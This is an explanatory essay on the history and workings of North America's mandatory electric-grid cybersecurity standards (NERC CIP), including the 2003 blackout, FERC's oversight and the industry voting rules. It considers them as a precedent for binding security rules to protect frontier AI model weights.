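# Mandatory Electric-Grid Cybersecurity Standards (NERC CIP) as a Precedent for Enforceable AI Security

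## The grid, its regulators and the question about AI labs

The NERC CIP standards are the cybersecurity rules for North America's high-voltage electricity grid. Companies that own or run parts of the grid have had to follow them since 2008. Auditors check compliance, and companies that fall short can be fined. This record now interests people working on how to prevent the theft of the most advanced AI models, and on whether the companies that build those models should face legally binding security rules.

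### The bulk power system

Power plants generate electricity, a transmission network carries it over long distances at high voltage, and a distribution network delivers it at lower voltage to homes and businesses. The CIP standards concern generation and transmission, which American law groups together as the bulk power system. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act defines this system as the facilities and control systems necessary for operating an interconnected transmission network, plus the energy from power plants needed to keep that network reliable. The definition excludes local distribution.

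The bulk power system consists of equipment that many separate owners have connected, and no single company runs it. Across very large areas, the generators turn in step at the same frequency. The statutory term for such an area is "interconnection." The western interconnection serves more than 90 million people in all or part of 14 US states, two Canadian provinces and a small part of Mexico, according to WECC, the body that oversees reliability there.

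Running in step lets utilities help each other when demand is high, but it also lets failures spread. When a major line fails, the power it was carrying shifts at once onto the remaining lines, whoever owns them. If one of those overloads, protective equipment switches it off and its power shifts onto other lines in turn. The statute's definition of an interconnection includes the risk that the failure of one component may hurt other operators' ability to keep their own parts running reliably. In August 2003, a cascade of this kind cut power to more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

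A utility with poor security also puts its neighbours at risk. A former president of NERC described the transmission grid as "only as strong as its weakest link", a remark quoted in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a history of the regime by two lawyers at the federal energy regulator. A utility that skimps on security keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the risk. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of American security regimes for the research organisation RAND, uses the grid as its leading example of a sector where common rules grew out of this weak-link problem.

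### Control systems and office systems

Much of what the CIP standards protect is operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control a physical process. Operators in a control centre watch the state of the grid on a supervisory system and send commands to small computers in substations and power plants. These computers carry out the commands, for example by opening a circuit breaker, and send measurements back.

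An intruder who reaches these machines can send a false command that blacks out a district or damages equipment that takes a long time to replace. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* that these physical risks reverse the usual security priorities. On a bank's office network, confidentiality comes first, then the accuracy of the data, then staying online. In a substation, staying online comes first, because a communication delay of a few seconds can damage equipment or destabilise the grid. Accurate commands and measurements come second, and confidentiality comes last.

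Ordinary security advice is hard to follow on the grid. Installing an update and restarting is a small nuisance on a laptop, but grid equipment works in real time, and its owners usually cannot stop it for long. Many sites are remote and unstaffed, and older devices often cannot take updates over the network, so even renewing a digital certificate, which an office IT department can do centrally, may require someone to drive to the site. Some older devices also lack the computing power for encryption or authentication. Several communication protocols still in use have no built-in way to authenticate a sender, so a forged command looks just like a real one.

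For a long time physical isolation made up for some of this, but that protection has weakened because companies have connected their control systems to their business networks for remote maintenance, billing and data analysis. Attackers on the internet can now reach equipment designed when security was less of a concern.

### NERC, FERC and the companies on the register

Three layers of organisations are responsible for the rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent US government agency, is at the top. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is below it. NERC is a non-profit that the electricity industry founded in 1968 as a voluntary council, and it develops and enforces reliability standards. The 2005 law that gave it this role specifies that it is not a department or agency of the government. NERC must be independent of the companies it oversees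 while giving them fair representation in its decisions.

NERC delegates most of the day-to-day checking to six regional entities. WECC is one; the others cover Texas, the Midwest, the Northeast, the Southeast and a band of states around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic. Their staff carry out audits and spot checks and receive companies' reports of their own violations. FERC supervises both NERC and the regional entities. It can review penalties, and it approves proposed standards or orders changes to them. Once FERC approves a standard, compliance is mandatory. NERC also works in Canada and northern Baja California, Mexico, where FERC has no authority. Alaska and Hawaii, which have separate grids, are outside the regime.

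The companies at the bottom are the registered entities. The statute binds all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, and NERC narrows that broad group with a register. Its published criteria sort companies by what they do, such as owning generators, operating transmission lines, or balancing supply and demand across an area. Some categories have size thresholds, but NERC can register a company below the threshold if its equipment matters enough to the grid's reliability. Each standard lists the categories it applies to. A company can contest its registration, first within NERC and then before FERC, though First and Faugust count only about 35 such appeals since 2007.

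For most of the time the regime has existed, NERC's register has listed between 1,200 and 1,400 companies. The total recently passed 1,800, after FERC pushed NERC to add the owners and operators of wind farms, solar farms and similar plants. About 450 of the registered companies are in WECC's region. Registered companies vary widely in size, and a rule that a large utility can manage may be a heavy burden for a small municipal one.

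Most of NERC's standards are unrelated to hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Reliability and Power System Resilience* gives the example of clearance between power lines and trees. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues' interview study of people who write, apply and audit the rules, counts 14 of these standards, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-015. The first requires a company to identify and grade its important computer systems. Others cover staff training, the boundaries of control networks, software patches, incident response and suppliers. Together they set a baseline, a minimum set of controls for every covered company.

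### What AI labs have to protect

A frontier lab develops AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which shaped most later discussion, explains why a thief would target the weights first. They are the product of the lab's entire investment in computing power, data and engineering. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It estimated that running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring the lab places on its own users.

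Foreign governments have an obvious interest in stealing the weights of AI models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national effort on AI security, Nevo counts sophisticated state hackers among the main threats and expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A state could also steal weights without hacking. RAND lists 38 ways to get at them, in nine categories, including bribing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons.

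The main worry with model weights is that someone will copy them, so confidentiality matters most, unlike at a substation. But labs, like utilities, have customers who expect service at any hour. Those customers use the models over the internet, so a lab cannot simply lock the weights in a room with no network connection. Weights are still easier to guard than the techniques and design knowledge behind the models, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with. That knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

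At present, the security of model weights depends largely on the labs' own policies. Several labs have published frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Mitch and colleagues point out that these promises are not legally binding, and that the labs differ in how they measure capability, where they set their thresholds and which controls they intend to use. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of outside documents for their controls, including those from US government agencies (such as the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue of controls), accountants (the SOC 2 criteria) and international standards bodies (ISO/IEC 42001).

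Whether this is enough depends partly on the labs' incentives. The case for leaving them alone is that they have money, skilled staff and a strong commercial reason to protect their most valuable asset. But they are racing each other, and security slows work down. A lab also has little reason to pay for protection against the harm a theft would do to the public rather than to the lab itself. Mitch and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone would produce defences against the most capable states.

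"Enough" needs a measure, and the one in common use is RAND's set of five security levels. Each level names the attacker that a system should be able to withstand:

- SL1: a system that can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks.
- SL2: a system that can likely stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy opportunity and make only a moderate effort.
- SL3: a system that can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
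- SL4: a system that can likely stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: a system that could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The wording softens at the top, from "likely" to "could plausibly", and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. The measures RAND lists grow steeply with each level, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version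 of a standard for that level.

### Authorship, force and strictness

RAND cautions that its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. This caveat is useful because arguments about rules for AI labs tend to conflate three separate properties of a standard.

Security standards differ in authorship, force and strictness. The author may be a government agency, an industry body working by consensus, or some combination. Force means what happens to a company that ignores the standard, which may be nothing, the loss of a contract, or a fine under federal law. Strictness means how capable an attacker the required measures would stop. RAND's levels are a scale of strictness and don't specify who should write the rules or whether anyone should have to obey them.

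A standard can have one of these properties without the others. NIST SP 800-53 is a government document, but a lab that cites it in a voluntary framework takes on no legal duty to follow it. The payment card industry wrote its own data security standard and enforces it on merchants and banks through its own consortium. RAND's SL5 measures are about as strict as any proposed for a private company, but no one is required to follow them.

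Mitch and colleagues suggest that industries may tend to regulate themselves less strictly than a government would, and they cite a review which found that the grid's standards did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommends. But their comparison also includes the security programme for chemical plants, where government authorship did not keep the rules demanding or even current. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the programme, went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance.

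Mitch and colleagues class the grid's arrangement as co-regulation, in which industry drafts the rules and a government agency approves them and gives them legal force. People from the companies that will have to comply help write the CIP standards by consensus. Once FERC approves the standards, those companies can be fined for breaking them. A standard can therefore be both mandatory and consensus-based, although debate about AI labs sometimes treats the two as opposites. When Congress stepped in after the 2003 blackout, it left the drafting with the industry's own organisation but made companies subject to penalties for ignoring the standards.

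## How voluntary grid standards became binding law

For nearly four decades, no federal law required companies to follow NERC's reliability rules. Congress changed that with a law passed in 2005, two years after the worst blackout in US history. Binding cybersecurity rules followed in 2008 under the same law, although no cyberattack had caused the blackout.

### Four conditions for an enforceable standard

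A standard is enforceable if it meets four conditions:

- The law obliges the company to comply.
- The text is precise enough that an outsider can tell when a company has broken it.
- Someone other than the company inspects.
- A company that breaks the standard faces a sanction.

These depend on one another. An auditor can do little with a rule that requires only "adequate" protection, and the threat of a fine has little effect if nobody looks for violations. Mitch and colleagues use a similar list: a capable institution in charge, security requirements, verification and enforcement. They found that fewer companies complied where one of these was weak. They don't list a legal duty separately, because their list also has to fit schemes that companies join by choice. One of their proposals for AI labs is a "voluntary but binding" certification programme.

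The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, already works in roughly this way. To take card payments, a shop signs a contract with a bank that commits it to the standard's detailed requirements. The largest merchants bring in an outside assessor, while many small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. A shop that falls short can face charges passed down from the card companies or lose the ability to take cards. But PCI DSS is less enforceable than the grid's standards now are, because the duty comes from a contract. It binds only those who sign, and if the card companies and banks choose to overlook a violation, no public agency can use the contract to enforce the standard.

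A safety policy that an AI lab publishes voluntarily falls well short of binding law. Parts of it may be precise, but the lab wrote it and can change it. The lab also decides whether it has complied, unless it invites someone else to check, and the main consequence of breaking the policy is embarrassment. A law could require labs to follow the policies they publish, but a lab could then protect itself by publishing a vaguer one.

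NERC's rules before 2005 are harder to classify because they were written down and subject to some auditing, but no national law required companies to follow them and there were no fines. Some regions had gone further on their own. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that many western companies put clauses in their wholesale power contracts requiring both sides to follow the reliability standards. In the Northeast, companies that fell out of compliance faced increasing scrutiny from their peers and the public. New York State had mandatory rules that were stricter than NERC's. The task force thought the western and northeastern arrangements had helped. Across most of the continent, though, a company could ignore a NERC rule without formal penalty.

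### Three decades of peer pressure

On 9 November 1965, a protective device in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power from a generating plant towards Toronto. The operators did not know the load at which the device was set to act. The other four lines took on the extra power and shut off one after another within 2.5 seconds. The disturbance spread through much of the northeastern United States and Ontario and cut power to 30 million people, some for 13 hours.

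In 1962 the industry had set up an informal committee that wrote voluntary operating guides. After the blackout, the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended something more substantial, and in 1968 the utilities founded the council that became NERC. The council kept the voluntary approach, and according to First and Faugust, compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

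Peer pressure was a reasonable way to run a grid while there were few companies, they competed little, and a utility that caused trouble for its neighbours had to go on dealing with them. The opening of wholesale electricity markets in the 1990s weakened these conditions. More companies were trading power, some with little experience of operating in an interconnected system. Utilities also became less willing to spend money on reliability when it brought in no revenue, and companies that followed every rule now had to worry about competitors that didn't.

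NERC was poorly placed to push back. It made decisions by a vote of its members, so companies could weaken the rules that would apply to them. Its budget, about $13 million a year by the time of the 2003 blackout, came from ten regional councils, which collected dues from the companies. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that this arrangement compromised the independence of both NERC and the councils. It put much of the blame for unclear or lenient standards on the industry that had drafted and voted on them.

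Utilities often failed to act on the recommendations from one blackout before the next one happened. In August 1996, power lines in the Northwest sagged into untrimmed trees, setting off a cascade of failures that cut power to 7.5 million people across the West. Investigators urged utilities to pay closer attention to the land under their lines. In 2003, power lines again failed after touching trees, which started another blackout.

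### The industry drafts its own law

By 1997, NERC's leaders had concluded that voluntary compliance would not survive competition. A panel appointed by NERC recommended turning NERC into a body that could enforce mandatory standards, under government oversight but still drawing on the industry's technical knowledge. A task force advising the Department of Energy reached much the same view. Its 1998 final report made 28 recommendations, 15 of which concerned this change.

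NERC took its model from finance, where stock exchanges and the National Association of Securities Dealers wrote and enforced rules for their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. NERC redesigned its board, drafting process and compliance programme along those lines, then led the drafting of a law that would give it matching powers. The hardest arguments were about how to divide responsibility between the states and the federal government, and how much to leave to the regions. In February 1999 NERC's board approved a compromise text. According to First and Faugust, its supporters included the associations of private, municipal and cooperative utilities, large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron.

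Industries rarely ask for penalties against themselves, but on a shared grid the careful companies had reason to want careless ones fined. The bill also let the industry keep drafting the standards, which is a milder form of regulation than having an agency write them.

Members of Congress attached the language to several larger bills on restructuring the electricity industry, but none became law. A House bill of the 2001–02 Congress, the *National Electricity Reliability Act*, would have added a section 215 on an "electric reliability organization" to the Federal Power Act. Congress eventually enacted a section with that number, but only after another blackout.

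### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, control-room computers failed at FirstEnergy, a utility serving northern Ohio, and its operators lost track of the condition of their network. Starting at 15:05, three of the company's main transmission lines touched trees and shut off. The operators did not understand what was happening and took no effective action. Just before 16:06 another major line shut off, and within about six minutes the failure had spread across the Northeast and into Ontario.

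The blackout affected parts of eight states and one province and interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada's economic output fell by 0.7 per cent that August. The day after the blackout, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien ordered a joint investigation.

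The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force used a computer model to reconstruct the state of the grid just before the first of the three lines failed. The system could then have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components, so the heat, heavy demand and earlier equipment failures had not caused the blackout by themselves. The outcome depended on how companies had prepared and how they responded. Under NERC's rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to return its system to a safe state after losing a line. It did not do so, and it did not properly warn its neighbours.

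NERC identified seven violations of its policies, four by FirstEnergy and three by the regional organisations responsible for monitoring the wider area. The task force believed that if everyone had followed the existing rules, the disturbance would not have happened or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's territory.

That finding makes a strong case for penalties, but the investigators also found serious faults in the rules. Overgrown trees had disabled three major lines, yet NERC's standards set no requirements for managing vegetation, so adding penalties to the 2003 text would still have left companies free to neglect their trees. A policy on coordination between regions was so vague that the investigators could not identify exactly how the organisations had broken it. Audits were irregular and incomplete, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem. NERC's rules therefore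 fell short on all four conditions, not only in lacking fines.

The task force made 46 recommendations. It said the most important was for Congress to pass the reliability provisions in the energy bills then before it and make the standards mandatory, with penalties. It said only that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

### Why Congress acted this time

Earlier blackouts had not led to mandatory standards. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council, and the western blackout of 1996 led to technical recommendations. The industry had also asked for mandatory standards, but Congress had had NERC's draft for more than four years without enacting it. After the 2003 blackout, official investigators pointed to broken rules and the lack of power to enforce them. If they had blamed a freak storm, the case for mandatory standards would have been much weaker.

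Congress also had a remedy ready, since the years of negotiation over state and federal powers had already taken place. First and Faugust credit the blackout with creating the political momentum for the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and they note that the Act used NERC's compromise language almost verbatim. Congress still took two years after the blackout to pass it.

One case can't show that every such law needs all three ingredients, but it does suggest that the work done before the blackout mattered. Without an agreed draft, Congress would have had to settle the industry's late-1990s disputes after the blackout.

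### What section 215 supplied

The Energy Policy Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under the section's current text, the companies it covers "shall comply" with the standards that take effect under it. This legal duty extends to government-owned and cooperative utilities, many of which are outside most of FERC's other powers.

NERC can penalise a company after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. It must then send the record to FERC, which can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. The penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after that filing. The amount must reasonably reflect the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it. FERC can also order compliance and impose penalties on its own initiative.

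The law requires NERC to be independent and relies on that independence for inspection. It calls for fair procedures and fees divided equitably among electricity users, which partly addresses the task force's concern about NERC's funding. The regional entities that do most of the inspections must have boards that are independent or balanced between different interests.

The remaining condition was a text precise enough for violations to be identified, which Congress could not supply in a paragraph of statute. Under Section 215, FERC may approve a standard only if it is just, reasonable and in the public interest. It must send back any standard it rejects, and it can order NERC to propose one on a particular subject. Precision would depend on years of drafting by the industry, with ballots on each standard, and on FERC's willingness to object.

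The law does not authorize NERC or FERC to order companies to build new power plants or transmission lines. States can still regulate the safety and reliability of service within their borders, as long as their rules do not contradict a federal standard. A special exception lets New York set stricter rules, provided they do not make the grid less reliable elsewhere.

Section 215 did not name NERC as the single national reliability organisation. Anyone could apply, though NERC had spent years preparing for the role. FERC finalised the rules for choosing the organisation on 2 February 2006, NERC applied in April, and FERC certified it in July. According to First and Faugust, FERC needed about eighteen months to set up a reliability office, write the rules, certify NERC and approve a first set of 83 standards. Most of the preparatory work had been done earlier.

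### Canada's separate route

FERC has no authority outside the United States, so section 215 only urges the President to negotiate agreements with Canada and Mexico, and it requires the certified organisation to seek recognition there.

In Canada, standards become binding mainly through the provinces, each of which can pass legislation or have its regulator adopt them. Several provinces had passed laws or begun preparing a legal framework by the time the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported in 2004. The task force asked the two countries to make their standards identical or at least compatible. When NERC filed its first mandatory standards with FERC in 2006, it also filed them with authorities in eight provinces and with Canada's National Energy Board. This arrangement lets one body write rules for a shared grid while each government decides how to enforce them in its own territory.

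### Cybersecurity becomes part of reliability

Investigators of the 2003 blackout looked hard for a cyberattack. A computer worm called Blaster had appeared three days before the blackout, and al-Qaeda claimed responsibility. The task force's security group found no evidence that the worm or any malicious actor had contributed. A software failure may well have contributed, but nobody had caused it deliberately.

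The same group did find weak security at some of the companies it examined. Control systems ran software services they did not need, access was loosely controlled, and updates were poorly managed. The group had interviewed only a handful of organisations close to the origin of the blackout, so its findings could not describe the whole industry. But the industry had received a warning in January 2003, when the Slammer worm disabled monitoring computers at an idle FirstEnergy nuclear plant. NERC concluded that the worm had also blocked commands at other utilities, though without causing outages.

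On 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout, NERC issued a temporary cybersecurity standard, Urgent Action Standard 1200, and was planning a permanent replacement. The task force recommended that Congress make the security standards mandatory in the same legislation as the standards for tree trimming and operator training.

Congress followed that approach. Section 215 includes "cybersecurity protection" in its definition of a reliability standard. Its definition of reliable operation requires that a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", not cause cascading failures. Cybersecurity rules could therefore become binding without a cyber disaster or a separate law. But the law protects computers only because they help keep the grid running, and it gives NERC no general mandate to protect a utility's secrets or its customers' data.

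The permanent standards took several years to develop and approve. ERCOT (2008), the Texas grid operator, outlined the steps in a presentation. Drafting started in June 2004. The industry approved the eight standards, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-009, in March 2006, and they replaced the temporary standard that June. NERC sent them to FERC in August 2006, and FERC spent 72 weeks on review, public comment and writing its decision. Until that decision took effect, there was no federal duty to follow the CIP standards.

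FERC approved all eight standards in January 2008 in Order 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. The order took effect on 7 April. NERC phased in the requirements, so audits against the full set came later.

FERC made the standards mandatory despite its doubts about them, rather than returning them and leaving the grid without binding cybersecurity rules in the meantime. In the same order, it directed NERC to develop significant modifications, including removing language that let companies apply the requirements according to "reasonable business judgment". With that language in place, an auditor would have struggled to prove a violation, because the company could cite its own judgment as a defence.

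FERC approved the 162 risk ratings that NERC had proposed for use in setting penalties, but ordered changes to 43 of them. Each rating indicates how much harm violating a requirement could do to the grid. FERC also told NERC to follow the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, and find out whether its security standards would protect the grid better (FMLink, *New FERC reliability standards protect against cyber security breaches*, 2008).

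Companies thus had a legal duty to follow standards that their regulator already considered inadequate in places. FERC set a deadline of 31 March 2013, more than five years after it issued Order 706, for NERC to submit standards that fully complied with the order.

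## Rules written by industry and approved by a regulator

FERC found faults in the eight CIP standards it approved in 2008, but it could not correct them itself. Under the Federal Power Act, NERC proposes the text of each standard. Volunteers from the electricity industry draft it, and the companies that will have to comply vote on the draft. When FERC wants a change, it has to order one and wait for the industry to write it.

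### From request to final draft

Anyone can request a new standard, or a change to an existing one, by submitting a Standard Authorization Request. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, describes the next steps. An elected industry body, the Standards Committee, decides whether the request is complete enough to guide drafting. It can accept the request, return it for more work or reject it. If it accepts the request, it opens a 30-day public comment period and appoints a drafting team.

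The team first revises the request in response to the comments, and it must get the committee's permission before drafting the standard. It then writes the requirements, a timetable for bringing them into force, and the ratings NERC will use to judge how serious a violation is.

The first draft is open for comment for at least 45 days, and members vote on it during the last ten. If it fails, the drafting team usually revises it and holds another round of comment and voting, which it can repeat as often as necessary. Once a draft has passed and the team has no more substantive changes, members vote a final time, and their earlier votes stand unless they change them. The team can skip this final ballot if the previous one reached 85 per cent approval. If NERC's board then adopts the standard, NERC files it with FERC and the Canadian authorities.

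The white paper calls the repeated rounds a "Lather, Rinse, Repeat" cycle. It attributes many failed ballots to companies reading drafts "through a compliance lens", checking how an auditor might apply each phrase. This caution is reasonable, because a badly worded requirement can get a careful company fined. But it also means a draft can fail over its wording even when most voters agree with its purpose.

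### How the votes count

The voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. Each standard has its own pool of voters, who must sign up during the first 30 days of the first comment period. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives the segments equal weight, so that the biggest group cannot outvote the rest through numbers alone. It also states that no single interest should be able to defeat a proposal.

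A draft has to pass two tests. At least 75 per cent of the pool must return a ballot, and abstentions count towards this quorum. The weighted share of yes votes must also reach two-thirds. To calculate that share, let *a* be the number of yes votes in a segment and *n* the number of no votes that come with a written comment. NERC ignores abstentions and unexplained no votes at this stage. A segment's weight, *w*, is 1 if it has ten or more countable votes, and (*a* + *n*)/10 if it has fewer. Then:

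approval = sum of [*w* × *a*/(*a* + *n*)] ÷ sum of *w*

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) applies this to an invented pool of 496 members, of whom 480 return a ballot.

| Segment | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 0.833 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Utilities serving customers | 60 | 35 | 0.632 |
| Utilities dependent on others' transmission | 50 | 20 | 0.714 |
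| Generators | 7 | 10 | 0.412 |
| Brokers and marketers | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Small customers | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Governments and regulators | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 7 | 3 | 0.700 |

The eight shares add up to 5.491. Dividing by eight gives 0.686, just above the pass mark of 0.667, so the standard passes.

If two of the six brokers and marketers who voted yes had voted no, their segment's share would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, the total to 5.291, and the result to 0.661. The standard would have failed, and the drafting team would have faced another round, because of two votes out of 462. For transmission owners to have the same effect, 38 of them would have had to switch sides. A handful of companies in a small segment can therefore delay a rule by months when a vote is close.

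Companies can also stall a draft by not voting. In NERC's second example, the weighted approval is 83.1 per cent, but only 177 of the 275 pool members (64.4 per cent) return a ballot, so the draft fails for lack of a quorum.

A company and its affiliates can vote once in every segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns transmission lines, runs power plants and supplies customers may have three votes. Some respondents to a NERC survey claimed that such large utilities can dominate the process. The segments for large and small customers have long had few members, and a segment with only four voters carries only 0.4 of full weight. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and total membership fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024. The formula was meant to balance the industry against the people who pay for and depend on the grid, but too few of those people take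 part for it to work.

### What FERC can order

Section 215 lets FERC approve a standard, send it back or order one on a particular subject, but FERC cannot draft or edit standards itself. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when judging a standard's content. FERC's regulations let it set a deadline when it orders a standard, as FERC (2026) noted in a July order.

These orders can be detailed. FERC's Order 901, issued in 2023, called for standards on solar, wind and other equipment that connects to the grid through power electronics. FERC required the standards in three batches because there was so much to write, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). FERC can thus settle much of a rule's substance in advance, but the industry's drafters still write the wording that auditors will apply.

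The industry can vote down a draft standard that FERC has ordered, but this is not an absolute veto. Under Section 321 of NERC's rules, the board can complete the standard itself once the ballots have failed to produce one that answers FERC's order. NERC had this power for more than a decade without using it, then used it twice in 2024. One case concerned whether solar and similar plants stay connected during a disturbance, and the other concerned generators in cold weather.

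Section 215A, which Congress added to the Federal Power Act in 2015, gives the Energy Department a separate power for emergencies. The President must first declare a grid security emergency in writing. This can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a severe solar storm or a physical attack that threatens critical equipment. The Secretary of Energy may then order NERC, the regional entities or the companies concerned to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing if necessary. An order lasts up to 15 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 15 more days at a time, but each renewal needs a new written determination from the President. The government can therefore direct the response to an attack, but a permanent duty to patch software or monitor a network still has to come through NERC's drafting process.

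### Physical security after Metcalf

On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. On 7 March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a physical security standard that would require companies to identify their most critical sites, assess the threats to them and carry out a plan to protect them.

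NERC's usual comment periods would have used up most of the 90 days, so it shortened them and filed CIP-014 on 23 May. The standard covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC approved it that November, in Order 802, but ordered NERC to remove "widespread" because it was concerned that companies could use the undefined term to leave out important substations. NERC removed the word in version 2.

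CIP-014 had reached version 3 by late 2022, when attackers hit six substations in Oregon and Washington. On 3 December, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 42,000 customers without power during a cold spell. *CIP-014-4 Approved*, a history of version 4 by the security firm Ampyx Cyber, reports that twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard covered enough sites, whether its risk assessment needed firmer criteria, and whether every transmission substation should have some minimum protection.

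NERC answered in April 2023 that the standard already covered enough sites. It also opposed a universal minimum, arguing that a fixed baseline would not protect against a sophisticated or coordinated attack. It recommended combining security controls with measures such as spare equipment. NERC did find that companies were assessing their risks inconsistently because the requirement was too vague, and the revision addressed only that problem.

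The drafting team formed in November 2023 and hoped to send the standard to NERC's board by the end of 2024, but the board did not adopt it until 17 June 2026. According to the papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the first draft won 11.67 per cent approval in July 2024, the second 47.37 per cent that November, the third 57.27 per cent in July 2025 and the fourth 79.21 per cent in May 2026. The final ballot closed on 8 June at 80.05 per cent. FERC approved the standard on 10 September, and companies have until 1 October 2028 to comply.

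Version 4 requires companies to document how they assess risk, simulate how the grid would behave in the moments after an attack, and account for substations close to their own. Companies must also do an assessment at least every 36 months. Version 3 allowed 60 months for companies that had previously found no critical sites, and some commenters wanted to keep that interval to save money. The drafters refused, but they let companies choose which type of electrical fault to simulate if they justify the choice. The long process produced some stricter rules, but as Ampyx Cyber points out, the standard covers the same categories of site as before, and substations outside it still have no minimum protection.

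### Monitoring inside the network

The CIP standards already required companies to watch the boundary of their control networks. An intruder who got past it, for example with a stolen password or a compromised software update, could move between machines inside with less chance of detection. In Order 887, issued in January 2023, FERC gave NERC 15 months from the order's effective date to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside these networks.

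NERC filed CIP-015-1 in June 2024. FERC approved it on 26 June 2025 in Order 907 and immediately ordered NERC to extend its coverage. The first version covered activity inside the electronic security perimeter, the standards' term for the protected boundary. It left out some systems that control logins and door access, because these can sit outside the perimeter. NERC explains that an attacker could take over one of these systems and use it to reach the control equipment. FERC wanted a revised standard by 1 September 2026.

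In July 2025, NERC asked FERC to clarify how much of the network companies had to monitor. FERC replied in August that they had to monitor only the communication paths between the relevant devices and could ignore other traffic on a shared network. A broader reading would have made companies monitor many ordinary office machines.

The first draft won 84.33 per cent approval in January 2026, and the final ballot in March reached 87.33 per cent. FERC approved version 2 on 10 August in a two-page letter. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* stresses that the approval did not start the clock for companies, since the schedule depends on version 1. The duties begin in four stages:

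- 1 October 2028: monitoring inside the perimeter at control centres, for systems with a high impact rating and for medium-rated systems that outside networks can reach.
- 1 October 2029: the login and door-access systems at those control centres. Version 2 replaces version 1 on this date.
- 1 October 2030: the remaining medium-rated systems that outside networks can reach, such as those at substations.
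- 1 October 2031: the login and door-access systems for that last group.

The first binding duty begins more than five years after FERC's original order, and the last begins more than eight years after it. Drafting accounts for only part of that time, because FERC also spent a year reviewing version 1, and companies then have years to buy and install equipment.

The two standards suggest that a firm order from FERC speeds up drafting:

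| Version | What FERC asked for | Approved | Time from order to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-014-1 | A standard within 90 days (March 2014) | November 2014 | 8 months |
| CIP-014-4 | A study (December 2022) | September 2026 | 45 months |
| CIP-015-1 | A standard within 15 months (January 2023) | June 2025 | 29 months |
| CIP-015-2 | An extension within about a year (June 2025) | August 2026 | 13 months |

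The slowest of the four was the only one without an order to write a standard. But these are only four cases, and the tasks differed. CIP-015-2 added two kinds of system to an existing rule, while CIP-014-4 changed how companies carry out a difficult engineering study. Orders also don't guarantee agreement, since both of the standards that NERC's board had to complete in 2024 were written in response to FERC orders.

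### Capture and shared expertise

The obvious objection to this arrangement is that the companies write their own rules. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's, and *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* lists an industry's monopoly on technical expertise among its causes. A regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge may be unable to tell whether the solution they prefer is also good for the public. An industry body for AI security would raise the same problem, since the labs know their own systems best.

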